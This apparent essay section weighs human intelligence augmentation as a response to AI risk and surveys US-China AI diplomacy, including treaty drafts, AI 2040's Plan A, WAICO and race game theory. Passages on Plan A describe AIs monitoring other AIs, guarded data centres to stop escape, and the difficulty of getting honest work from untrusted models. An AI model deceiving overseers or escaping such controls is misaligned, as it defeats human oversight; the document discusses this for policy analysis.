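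The field is small enough that tsvibt, one of its main advocates, also helps recommend which projects should get the money, but doesn't make the final decisions. Projects on tsvibt's personal wish list include genetic methods, brain interfaces and public policy work. When a reader asked whether AI tools that augment people would qualify, tsvibt couldn't speak for the fund but said such a project would have to meet a high burden of proof.

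Yudkowsky and Soares have not announced a budget of their own. Their enhancement page has a form for people who want to help, and they offer to put respondents in touch with one another.

By contrast, the largest American technology companies spend $4 million on compute in just over three minutes, based on the Carnegie Endowment's figure of $670 billion for 2026. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because companies such as Neuralink, which makes brain implants, pay for some relevant work, and mainstream biology covers more. But very little of that work aims at large increases in intelligence.

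A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that $200 million to $1 billion might be enough to develop a strong genetic method within five or ten years. The grant round would provide at most a fiftieth of the lower figure. Even the higher figure is slightly less than the $1.1 billion that the middle powers' blueprint projected for a single leading training run in 2026, and ten willing governments could fund it with $100 million each.

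Another participant replies that the work would probably have to happen in a small, scientifically advanced country that would leave the researchers alone, such as Singapore or Costa Rica. That would be much quicker to arrange than an alliance, but the work would start before other countries had agreed on safety, consent or access. The estimate also covers only developing the method, not the years the children would need to grow up.

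## Whether augmentation could come in time

Augmentation can help with AI only if some method makes healthy people much smarter and those people are at work before anyone builds superintelligence. Today's methods have little effect, and the ones that might have a large effect would take decades.

### Choosing and editing embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and can test them before choosing one. Laboratories can combine the effects of thousands of small genetic differences into a score that predicts a trait. In 2024 the Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics was telling prospective customers to expect a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, both American companies, began selling scores that cover intelligence in 2025.

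A short calculation gives a similar figure. If a genetic score predicts 10% of the variation in IQ between people, one couple's embryos would differ in predicted IQ by a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.10 ÷ 2), or 3.4 points, because only about half of genetic variation shows up between siblings. The highest-scoring of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the couple's mean, a gain of 5.2 points. A hundred embryos would raise the gain only to 8.4 points, and a score that predicted 20% of the variation would raise the gain from ten embryos to 7.3. Many couples never have ten healthy embryos, and part of what a score predicts comes from the home that parents provide rather than from the child's genes. Children born from embryos selected this way are still too young for anyone to check the predictions.

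Supporters of augmentation want a gain of at least 30 to 50 IQ points. *FAQ*, a 2026 essay on whether AI will arrive too soon for genetic methods to matter, describes how they hope laboratories could achieve this, by repeating the selection many times before a pregnancy or by editing many genes at once. One supporter, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of a plan for slowing AI, thinks that in the first generation a gain of two standard deviations (30 points) is very likely and a gain of three to six (45 to 90 points) is fairly likely, but is unsure whether the effects of so many helpful genes would keep adding up in one person or level off. These numbers are extrapolated from natural differences between people, and nobody has tried the method.

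Repeated selection depends on growing eggs or sperm from other cells. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 eggs with the nuclei of skin cells. About 9% developed for six days after fertilisation, but with errors in their chromosomes. The team expected a clinical trial to be at least a decade away.

### Implants and gene therapy for adults

Supporters would prefer a method that works on adults, because an adult who became cleverer could start helping at once. So far, brain implants have mainly restored abilities that people had lost. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett and colleagues (2023) decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute. That was a great improvement for her, but ordinary conversation is about 160 words a minute.

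In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people can already take in information from the internet quickly by reading a screen. An implant would beat reading only if it could fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists don't know how the brain stores those. If they began to find out, AI researchers might use the half-finished results first. An alliance that paid for this work could end up funding discoveries that its own limits on AI were meant to prevent.

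Editing the genes in an adult's brain looks no closer. The reading list on the enhancement page of If Anyone Builds It includes a 2023 analysis arguing that this could make an adult much more intelligent. In 2026 kman, a pseudonymous co-author, wrote that the analysis had been "very overly optimistic" and that the idea needed big breakthroughs in both editing and delivery. kman now expects embryo methods to work first, quite likely within a couple of decades, but is starting an organisation to map the options for adults.

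*FAQ* gives several reasons to expect slow progress. Adult brains have lost much of the flexibility of children's brains, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier keep treatments out. Experiments would also be slow, because a volunteer might need months or years to learn to use a new ability, and that would give researchers only one result. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it would make a person better at philosophy. Embryo methods avoid this problem because millions of people have already supplied data on genes and intelligence. Its author would still probably drop work on embryo methods to join an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, if one existed.

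### Drugs, schooling and AI tools

Stimulants are the easiest method to test, and their effects are small. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled trials of three drugs. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved test performance by about 0.2 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.1, while amphetamine had no clear effect. Even the gain from methylphenidate would amount to about three points on an IQ scale and would wear off with the drug.

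Ordinary schooling does better. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ by one to five points. A government could raise its population's intelligence this way without new science or much controversy. But most future researchers already get many years of schooling, and it hasn't produced people far more intelligent than Einstein.

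AI tools can raise performance immediately without necessarily improving the user's own ability. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but when they took an exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided this harm, but it didn't improve exam scores.

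An AI tool may be enough for a government that needs good decisions next year, but it isn't enough for an alliance that wants people who can check an AI's work on alignment, because those people would be relying on AI to do the checking.

### A child born in 2028

A child born in 2028 will be 12 in 2040. A prodigy might do important mathematics at 20, as John von Neumann did, but most researchers finish their training later, so 2050 is an optimistic date for the first useful work. It is also optimistic because parents choosing embryos in time for a 2028 birth can expect only the five or so points calculated above. If a much stronger method reached clinics in 2036, the first children would turn 22 in about 2059.

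Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, gives the end of 2028 as his median date for AI doing all AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In his group's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments don't intervene. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033. On any of these dates, the child would still be in primary school or younger.

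*FAQ* admits that embryo methods are "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, but argues that nobody should be more than about 80% sure it will. Its reason is that today's systems do well where they have plenty of human work to copy, but still lag behind people in learning from few examples and forming new concepts. This argument gets harder to defend as AI does more original research.

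The essay also includes a calculation meant to persuade people who expect AGI soon. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already, and that augmentation would make the world safe after 50 years. Speeding up the work by ten years helps if AGI arrives between years 40 and 50. The chance of that is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. If the yearly chance is 10%, the result is about 1%, which is still a large reduction in extinction risk for a small field to achieve.

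The same calculation gives less support for augmentation as a main plan. If the yearly chance of AGI is 5%, there is an 87% chance that it arrives before the accelerated programme finishes in year 40. If the yearly chance is 10%, that rises to 98.5%. A median of two and a half years, close to Kokotajlo's, implies a yearly chance of about 25%, and finishing ten years sooner then adds only about one in 100,000 to the chance of finishing before AGI. Real forecasters don't assume a constant yearly chance, and most allow for the possibility that progress stalls. But on this calculation, augmentation is a hedge against being wrong about AI, unless governments can delay AGI.

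### Keeping pace, or deciding better

Enhancement might not keep people competitive with AI even if it arrived first. Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, argued that the methods on offer wouldn't let people keep up with AGI for more than a few weeks or months. AI research would keep improving the machines while human brains stayed much the same. A person linked to an AI would contribute less and less, until the pair was in effect an AI system. An advanced AI might also develop far more powerful technology, such as a working computer copy of a human brain, before people could.

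Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people can't keep up with AI. They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908 and raced against the Model T. Someone might eventually build a horse as fast as a racing car, but other people would have built the car first.

Shulman's objection therefore applies to the hope that enhanced people will compete with superintelligence, which the main supporters of augmentation don't share. Shulman thinks the benefit would have to come from better early decisions, such as aligning the first AGI successfully. Implants might also help the American and Chinese leaders show each other that they were telling the truth about a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter people to find a way out of the danger while governments keep AI development halted.

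This answers the objection about pace but makes augmentation depend on the halt. A few hundred brilliant researchers could help a great deal in 2055 if nobody had built superintelligence by then, but otherwise they would be too late to influence the early decisions. Two detailed proposals describe how governments might delay superintelligence that long.

### The MIRI team's agreement

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would stop the most dangerous AI development for as long as necessary, potentially decades. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides unanimously and can later admit other powers. A technical body under the council would carry out inspections and could update the limits.

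The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much, so developers would have to train new models with less compute than went into some models people already use. They could keep running existing models. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and MIRI's summary adds a ban on using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a finished model.

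To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence services, whistleblowers and inspections. Owners would then have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored facility. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

The ban on research is harder to accept, but without it, better algorithms would weaken the limit on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for ten years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes 59,000 times as much computing today. The draft restricts work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, but allows narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues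 think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so governments could interview them and rely on their co-workers to report violations.

The agreement could in principle last long enough for augmented children to grow up, but its text doesn't rely on them. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the limits once alignment research had succeeded for years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and governments could control misuse, after which a globally monitored project might develop AI cautiously. Their conditions don't include more intelligent researchers, and MIRI's summary doesn't mention augmentation either. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to keep the two issues separate.

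Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to the full treaty. They proposed starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and building up to it. MIRI's summary suggests that a crisis, a surge of public support or better-informed policymakers could change the politics. Any member could leave with a year's notice, so the treaty would last only as long as both great powers wanted it.

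### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story of what its authors think governments should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but think people can slow it down until the world is ready. In the story, the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

Kokotajlo set out the plan's four principles in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Governments would buy time by forbidding AI systems to improve themselves rapidly. Developers would publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could spot dangerous methods and hidden biases. Companies in several countries could catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapsed, governments would destroy the chips added since it began, so that a new race wouldn't start with far more computing power. To make that easier,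 the United States might build data centres in Mongolia and China might build them in Canada, so that each could disable the other's data centres without attacking its homeland.

Plan A differs sharply from the MIRI draft, which restricts research and forbids large new models. Plan A makes research public and lets models improve until the mid-2030s, when they would match the best human experts. Governments would then pause development and set vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that AIs from other companies and countries would monitor the ones doing this work, and guarded data centres would keep them from escaping.

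Alexander also explains why the authors don't want to wait much longer. They estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the rest might need more than a decade to become dangerous, but it might get there eventually as chips and algorithms kept improving. Treaties also break down. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before expiring in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

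Plan A relies on AI where the alliance would rely on augmented people. It uses machines at the level of top experts to solve alignment, and AI forecasters and advisers to help voters and politicians make better decisions. This avoids waiting for anyone to grow up, but it requires getting honest work out of machines that people can't yet fully trust. Yudkowsky and Soares think relying on such machines is a mistake.

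The build-up of computing power is another danger. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the computing power in use would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, or 10,000 times in all. If governments failed to destroy the chips when the deal collapsed, AI could improve itself much faster than if there had never been a deal. Kokotajlo says a variant that restricts chips instead of algorithms is very reasonable, but he still prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

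The story simply assumes that the American government makes good decisions, though it has other countries follow their own interests. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that it also assumes politicians will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The AI Futures Project itself thinks this is unlikely, and gave the plan or something like it a 5% to 20% chance.

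### Why the shutdown plan leaves enhancement out

The AI Futures Project also sketched Plan S, in which governments shut down AI development instead of slowing it. Plan S is the obvious place for augmentation, since a long shutdown would give augmented people time to grow up and leave them an unsolved problem to work on. When a reader of the project's announcement asked why the sketch didn't include augmentation, an author gave several reasons.

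The sketch was short and left its ending open. The author also thought enhancement was only one of several ways to prepare for superintelligence. Reliable lie detectors, better public debate or a rule that developers must prove their systems safe might help as much. Enhanced people might also race to build superintelligence, and their greater intelligence might get them there sooner. Finally, the author knew that the subject would provoke anger and wanted to raise it only if it was important.

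The reader replied that people would use the extra time for enhancement, and used the reversal test to argue that the world would be better off if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations higher. The author had imagined a small group of very gifted children, and thought it almost impossible to raise everyone's IQ that much within 30 years. Most people find the technology strange or abhorrent. Parents might wait until the first enhanced children had grown up before choosing it for their own. That would take at least 40 years, even if everything else went quickly.

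It seems unlikely that augmentation could reach the whole world in time, but the case for it doesn't require that. A few thousand exceptional researchers might be enough to make progress on alignment. A more serious objection is that many of the people now building AI at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent, and that hasn't stopped them from building it.

A shutdown would also have to last. One of Plan A's authors guesses that an international deal to slow or stop AI has a 35% to 40% chance of collapsing or becoming badly weakened within five years. If the risk stayed the same in each later five-year period, the deal would have only a 13% to 18% chance of lasting twenty years intact. Governments might grow used to the deal and strengthen it, but cheaper chips and better algorithms would make cheating easier. Anyone who expects augmented children to prevent a disaster has to explain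 why the deal would last through most of their childhood.

One commenter proposed destroying many of the chips, the factories and the machines that make them, so that the shutdown would be harder to reverse. The commenter estimates that if the treaty then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to get back to the frontier. This scheme suits augmentation best, and the commenter mentions genetic engineering as something to do in the meantime. But governments would have to wreck one of the world's most valuable industries. The author who replied thought the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but feared that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be a much greater threat in a world that had given up its other chips.

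### Would people accept it?

Americans are more open to some kinds of enhancement than to others. In a survey of 10,260 adults in late 2021, the Pew Research Center found that 56% thought widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would be bad for society, and 13% thought it would be good. They were evenly split on editing babies' genes to prevent serious disease, with 30% on each side and the rest unsure.

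Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, asked Americans about three ways to improve a child's chances of getting into a top university. They described each service as free and safe, a deliberately generous assumption, because the actual services are neither free nor known to be safe. 68% said they would be more likely than not to use test preparation, 38% embryo selection and 28% gene editing. That is enough demand for a market, but willingness to use embryo selection isn't the same as support for a government programme.

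*FAQ* expresses hope that medical uses will come first. The technology for reducing a child's risk of disease is almost the same as the technology for raising intelligence, and more parents want the medical use. The methods may well spread this way, but opponents can foresee this, and some would resist medical uses to prevent attempts to raise intelligence.

Disability-rights advocates object that choosing embryos without a particular trait implies that people who have it are worth less. Parents can answer that they are making a private choice and mean no insult, but this answer is weaker for an alliance, because its governments would be announcing that they needed cleverer citizens and would pay for them. American states sterilised tens of thousands of people in the twentieth century, many on the grounds that they were "feeble-minded", so the fear of official programmes to improve the population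 has a historical basis. Another worry is that support for people with intellectual disabilities would shrink as fewer were born.

The law already blocks the strongest methods in much of the world. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five with possible exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such trials. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and later made the practice a crime.

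Embryo selection is less restricted than editing. American clinics can score embryos for intelligence, while British law allows testing them only for approved medical conditions. A small group of willing states could therefore start with selection, but editing would require most of them to change their laws.

### Enhancement as a contest with China

Governments might also support enhancement for military reasons. The Belfer Center's *Augmentation Nation*, a brief published in October 2025 by Aditya Bhayana, Rupen Dajee and Sarah Davis, argues that China and Russia are moving ahead with fewer ethical restrictions while American efforts remain scattered among agencies. The brief proposes that the United States treat human augmentation as a field of defence on a par with cyber warfare or space. The White House would lead a national initiative, and the government would spend more on brain interfaces,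 gene therapies and exoskeletons (powered suits that add strength).

Military funding might far exceed what philanthropists have offered, but it would serve different purposes. An army wants soldiers who can march further or control a drone more easily, and pilots with faster reactions wouldn't help with alignment. An army would also probably keep its best results secret, which could bring back the fear of being overtaken that an alliance is meant to remove.

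The brief proposes an alliance of NATO and other American partners. Its members would agree on ethical limits and punish violations with sanctions and export controls, and only later discuss transparency and restraint with rivals. One suggested limit is a ban on gene edits that children can inherit. This would outlaw embryo editing, one of the few methods that supporters of augmentation expect to produce people clever enough to solve alignment.

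## Why the United States and China hold back

A slowdown agreement or an augmentation alliance with limits on AI would need both the United States and China to agree, and most designs for a joint AI project need at least the United States to agree. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Donald Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the same meeting President Xi Jinping wanted the technology to stay under human control.

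### Washington's case

Trump spoke of "superintelligence", or "SI", which he and his officials use to mean AI in general. He called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management, and said that the United States led the world in the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution. A government that believes this has little reason to want a joint project, because it would be sharing something it expects to own anyway.

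Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes the White House press pool's slightly different version of the remark, in which Trump opposed "any form of robust regulation". If the pool heard him correctly, he was rejecting strict rules at home as well as abroad.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using to break into computers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On this view, a slowdown would make Americans less safe unless China slowed down just as much.

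The administration cooperates with other countries but prefers groups it leads. The main one is Pax Silica, which Trump promotes as a way to protect the supply of AI and chips against China. At a Pax Silica meeting in San Francisco on 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration promising to cooperate on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

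The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, which compares the two governments' 2025 AI plans, describes the American approach as relying on private enterprise and alliances among democracies. Qatar and the Emirates aren't democracies, so the United States evidently also considers money and supply chains when choosing partners. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign the declaration, although the American chip supply depends on both.

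Pax Silica offers its members a club good: more secure access to the inputs needed to build AI. The declaration doesn't give members a share in American frontier models or limit how fast anyone builds such models. The United States can therefore have allies without giving up any control over its own AI.

### Beijing's case

In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" rather than one country's "solo performance", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). He also warned against "overstretching the national security concept", objecting to any country putting its own security above everyone else's. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* interprets the warning as a rebuke of American policy. The United States has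 restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022 on national security grounds.

The most developed version of the Chinese case is *Ai for the common good* (2026), an essay by the Dublin sociologist Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. Paraná argues that AI companies draw on generations of publicly funded science, creative work and everyday conversation, but keep most of the resulting power and profit. He wants public or international bodies to support some computing, datasets and general-purpose models, while leaving room for private firms. Few countries can afford this alone, so he thinks they have to cooperate.

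China's answer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more that signed at the end of July. By mid-August China counted 38 founding members. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no member of the G7 or the European Union. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026).

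WAICO's priorities are training, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Xi has offered developing countries 5,000 places on courses and seminars. This help is useful to countries with few engineers, but China gives up very little by providing it compared with sharing its best models or chips, and the agreement's reported terms don't require it to share either.

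According to the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), each member has one vote on the council, which decides by a two-thirds majority when it cannot reach consensus. If all 38 members voted, 26 could overrule China, whereas no coalition could outvote the United States in Forethought's joint project.

China has other sources of influence, though. It hosts WAICO's headquarters, and the agreement does not limit how much of the budget one donor may provide. The agreement also creates no permanent body of independent scientists and no compulsory way to settle disputes. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own, and leaves open whether they will shape WAICO's standards or adopt Chinese ones.

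Sytnik also explains why China would create a new body when the UN already exists. The UN can bring 193 states together to discuss principles, but it doesn't provide chips, cloud computing or rights to models. WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

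China has also invited the United States to join Waico. Its ambassador in Washington repeated the invitation before the Shenzhen meeting, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. But if the United States accepted, it would have one vote out of 39 in an organisation based in Shanghai, and it would still face the same Chinese competitors.

### Two states and a race

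Suppose two equal states must each choose between joining a shared AI project and racing ahead separately. The table shows what a state gets.

| | If the other state joins | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| It joins | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 1 |

Racing gives each state a payoff 1 higher than joining would, whatever the other state does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had joined.

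The payoff of 4 is right only if a state can win the race safely. Suppose a government thinks instead that a state hurrying to win might lose control of its AI, so that racing alone is worth only 2. Joining is then better if the other state joins (3 against 2), but racing is still better if the other state races (1 against 0). The right choice therefore depends on how likely the government thinks the other state is to join. Call that chance *p*. Joining is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so joining is better when *p* is more than one half.

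Fear of disaster would probably also make a race between the two states worth less than 1. If it were worth 0.5, a one-in-three chance that the other state would join would be enough to justify joining.

But fear of a disaster does little to prevent a race if only one government feels it. A government that values winning alone at 4 will race whatever its rival does. A frightened rival that knows this will race too, and each will get a payoff of 1. Both will also race if both are frightened but each believes the other is not. What leaders say in public therefore matters. A Chinese official who feared a disaster and heard the American president call AI almost completely good would have good reason to expect the United States to race.

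### Which game are they playing?

Much of the dispute over joint projects is about these numbers. Trump's remarks suggest that he puts the value of winning alone near 4. People who want a slowdown agreement put it at 2 or lower, and some think nobody would survive such a victory. The two sides can therefore recommend opposite policies even if they agree about the game theory.

It is harder to tell what Beijing believes. At their meeting in Shenzhen, Xi asked Trump to work with him to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's request suggests that China values a lone win at 2, but a government that wanted to catch up while its rival slowed down could make the same request, and Chinese companies are still building frontier models. According to Just Security,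 China poses as a champion of international cooperation partly in response to American export controls.

Some analysts doubt that the United States and China are racing toward the same goal. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, attributes the story of a desperate contest for superintelligence to American technology leaders and their supporters in government, and argues that China has different aims. The Atlantic Council describes China's approach as state-led and focused on controlling its own computing and data. If China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy and sell it abroad, it would lose less from a ban on superintelligence than Americans assume, and it might well agree to one.

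This is a hopeful reading, and American officials would take a risk by acting on it. A model built for factories can also write code for cyberattacks, and China could change its aims if it saw a chance to win. The two governments would need a way to show each other what they were actually building.

### The obstacles to joining

The United States believes it has a lead, which makes joining harder, as the example shows. If Washington expects to win a race against China, a race between the two might be worth 2 to it instead of 1. Even a government that feared disaster would then need to put the chance of China joining at two-thirds before joining became the better choice. Talks do not require the United States to give up its lead, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence has also made him more willing to hold them, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect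 from US-China AI safety talks*.

China has its own reason to wait, because it can hope for better terms later if it expects to need American chips less each year. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators argue further American controls would only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent, however, thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind.

The two governments mistrust each other even when their leaders are friendly. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt. China's commerce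 ministry threatened countermeasures. Singapore had signed the Pax Silica declaration the day before, so signing doesn't guarantee unrestricted access to chips.

Better inspection could partly make up for a lack of trust. Suppose both governments value a lone win at 4, but inspectors have an even chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to start racing too. Cheating then brings either 4 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 from joining honestly. The cheated state averages 0.5 instead of 0. With these numbers, joining is the better choice for a government that thinks the other is more likely than not to join, even if neither fears a disaster.

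Inspection conflicts with national sovereignty. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) asks how anyone could enforce limits on AI without monitoring its use worldwide. Monitoring equipment inside chips would help, but Ball warns that it would create a security weakness in every advanced chip and, at worst, let a government spy on everything the chips compute. Both governments also dislike outside authority. Trump objects to "globalist" rules, and China's 2023 proposal for governing AI included respect for national sovereignty as a principle alongside AI as a global public good.

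Military use is the hardest part to open to inspection. WAICO covers only civilian AI, so American membership would not have affected military use. Some members want to discuss it anyway. At WAICO's first summit in Beijing, an Iranian official accused the United States and Israel of using AI in a war that killed 168 students at a school, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let foreign inspectors into its military data centres, but a joint project that excluded them would leave each side worrying about the other's most dangerous systems.

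### Would an augmentation alliance be easier?

An agreement on augmentation alone would avoid one of these obstacles, because no country has a method for raising intelligence dramatically and so none has a large lead to give up. But if the agreement also limited AI, the United States would still lose its lead in AI, which is another reason to keep augmentation and AI limits separate.

Mistrust between the United States and China would still matter, and the two countries would have to keep it under control for decades. Compliance would be harder to check than with AI in one respect, because inspectors can look for enormous data centres but would struggle to tell an ordinary fertility clinic from one working for a secret government programme. But a country would gain less by cheating than it would by racing alone in AI, because augmented children would take years to grow up.

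Sovereignty might be a bigger problem for augmentation. National laws on choosing and editing embryos reflect religious and moral beliefs, and few voters would want a foreign council to overrule them. Military secrecy would apply mainly to implants and drugs for soldiers. It would apply more widely if the United States adopted the Belfer Center's defence plan for augmentation, and China could reasonably see that as the start of another race.

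### What the diplomacy of 2026 produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After their first summit, in Beijing in May, Trump said they had discussed "standard guardrails" for AI, but they signed nothing, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. China announced a dialogue on AI, but the United States had made no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared. The summit created a joint board to manage trade, but its focus on "non-sensitive goods" seemed to leave AI, advanced chips and military technology out of the bargaining, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

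The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. That month, the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report that called for guardrails and gave evidence of harm to human rights, children and democratic institutions. The panel also warned that governments need evidence to make rules but may not get it until it is too late to act. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres used the Dialogue to announce several initiatives, including a Global Fund for AI and a pledge on child safety.

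The Dialogue's strength is that every country can take part on formally equal terms. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that this is also its greatest difficulty, because so many governments struggle to agree on anything beyond the least demanding position they share. The diplomats who chaired it published an 18-page summary in September that repeatedly raised the protection of children. The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings, which would still be far from a treaty.

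The same week in Geneva, the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission to widen access to AI and build trust in it. Its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the commission doesn't include the American or Chinese governments, civil society groups or academics. The UN modelled it on a commission that has promoted broadband since 2010, but a quarter of the world's people are still offline.

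Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". A senior official at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, said that binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the present political climate. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, attributes the difficulty to incentives, because the states and companies with the power to govern AI hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use it for a common end. Chesterman found neither the appetite nor the money for an ambitious institution when governments discussed global AI governance at a UN summit in 2024.

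The two governments achieved more with each other in September, when Xi visited Washington and they agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel might help if, for example, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid and Washington had to convince Beijing that it wasn't an attack. But it will work only if both sides know what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP interviewed, asked whether the definition would cover a stolen model or a market crash.

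In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) had recommended in July that such talks stay modest. They want the two countries to exchange technical advice on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable AI, and to leave out export controls, open models and access to American systems. They also want each delegation to include senior officials and technical experts, because the wrong mix helped stall a 2024 meeting in Geneva. The narrow agenda makes agreement easier, but it removes most of the issues a joint project would have to settle.

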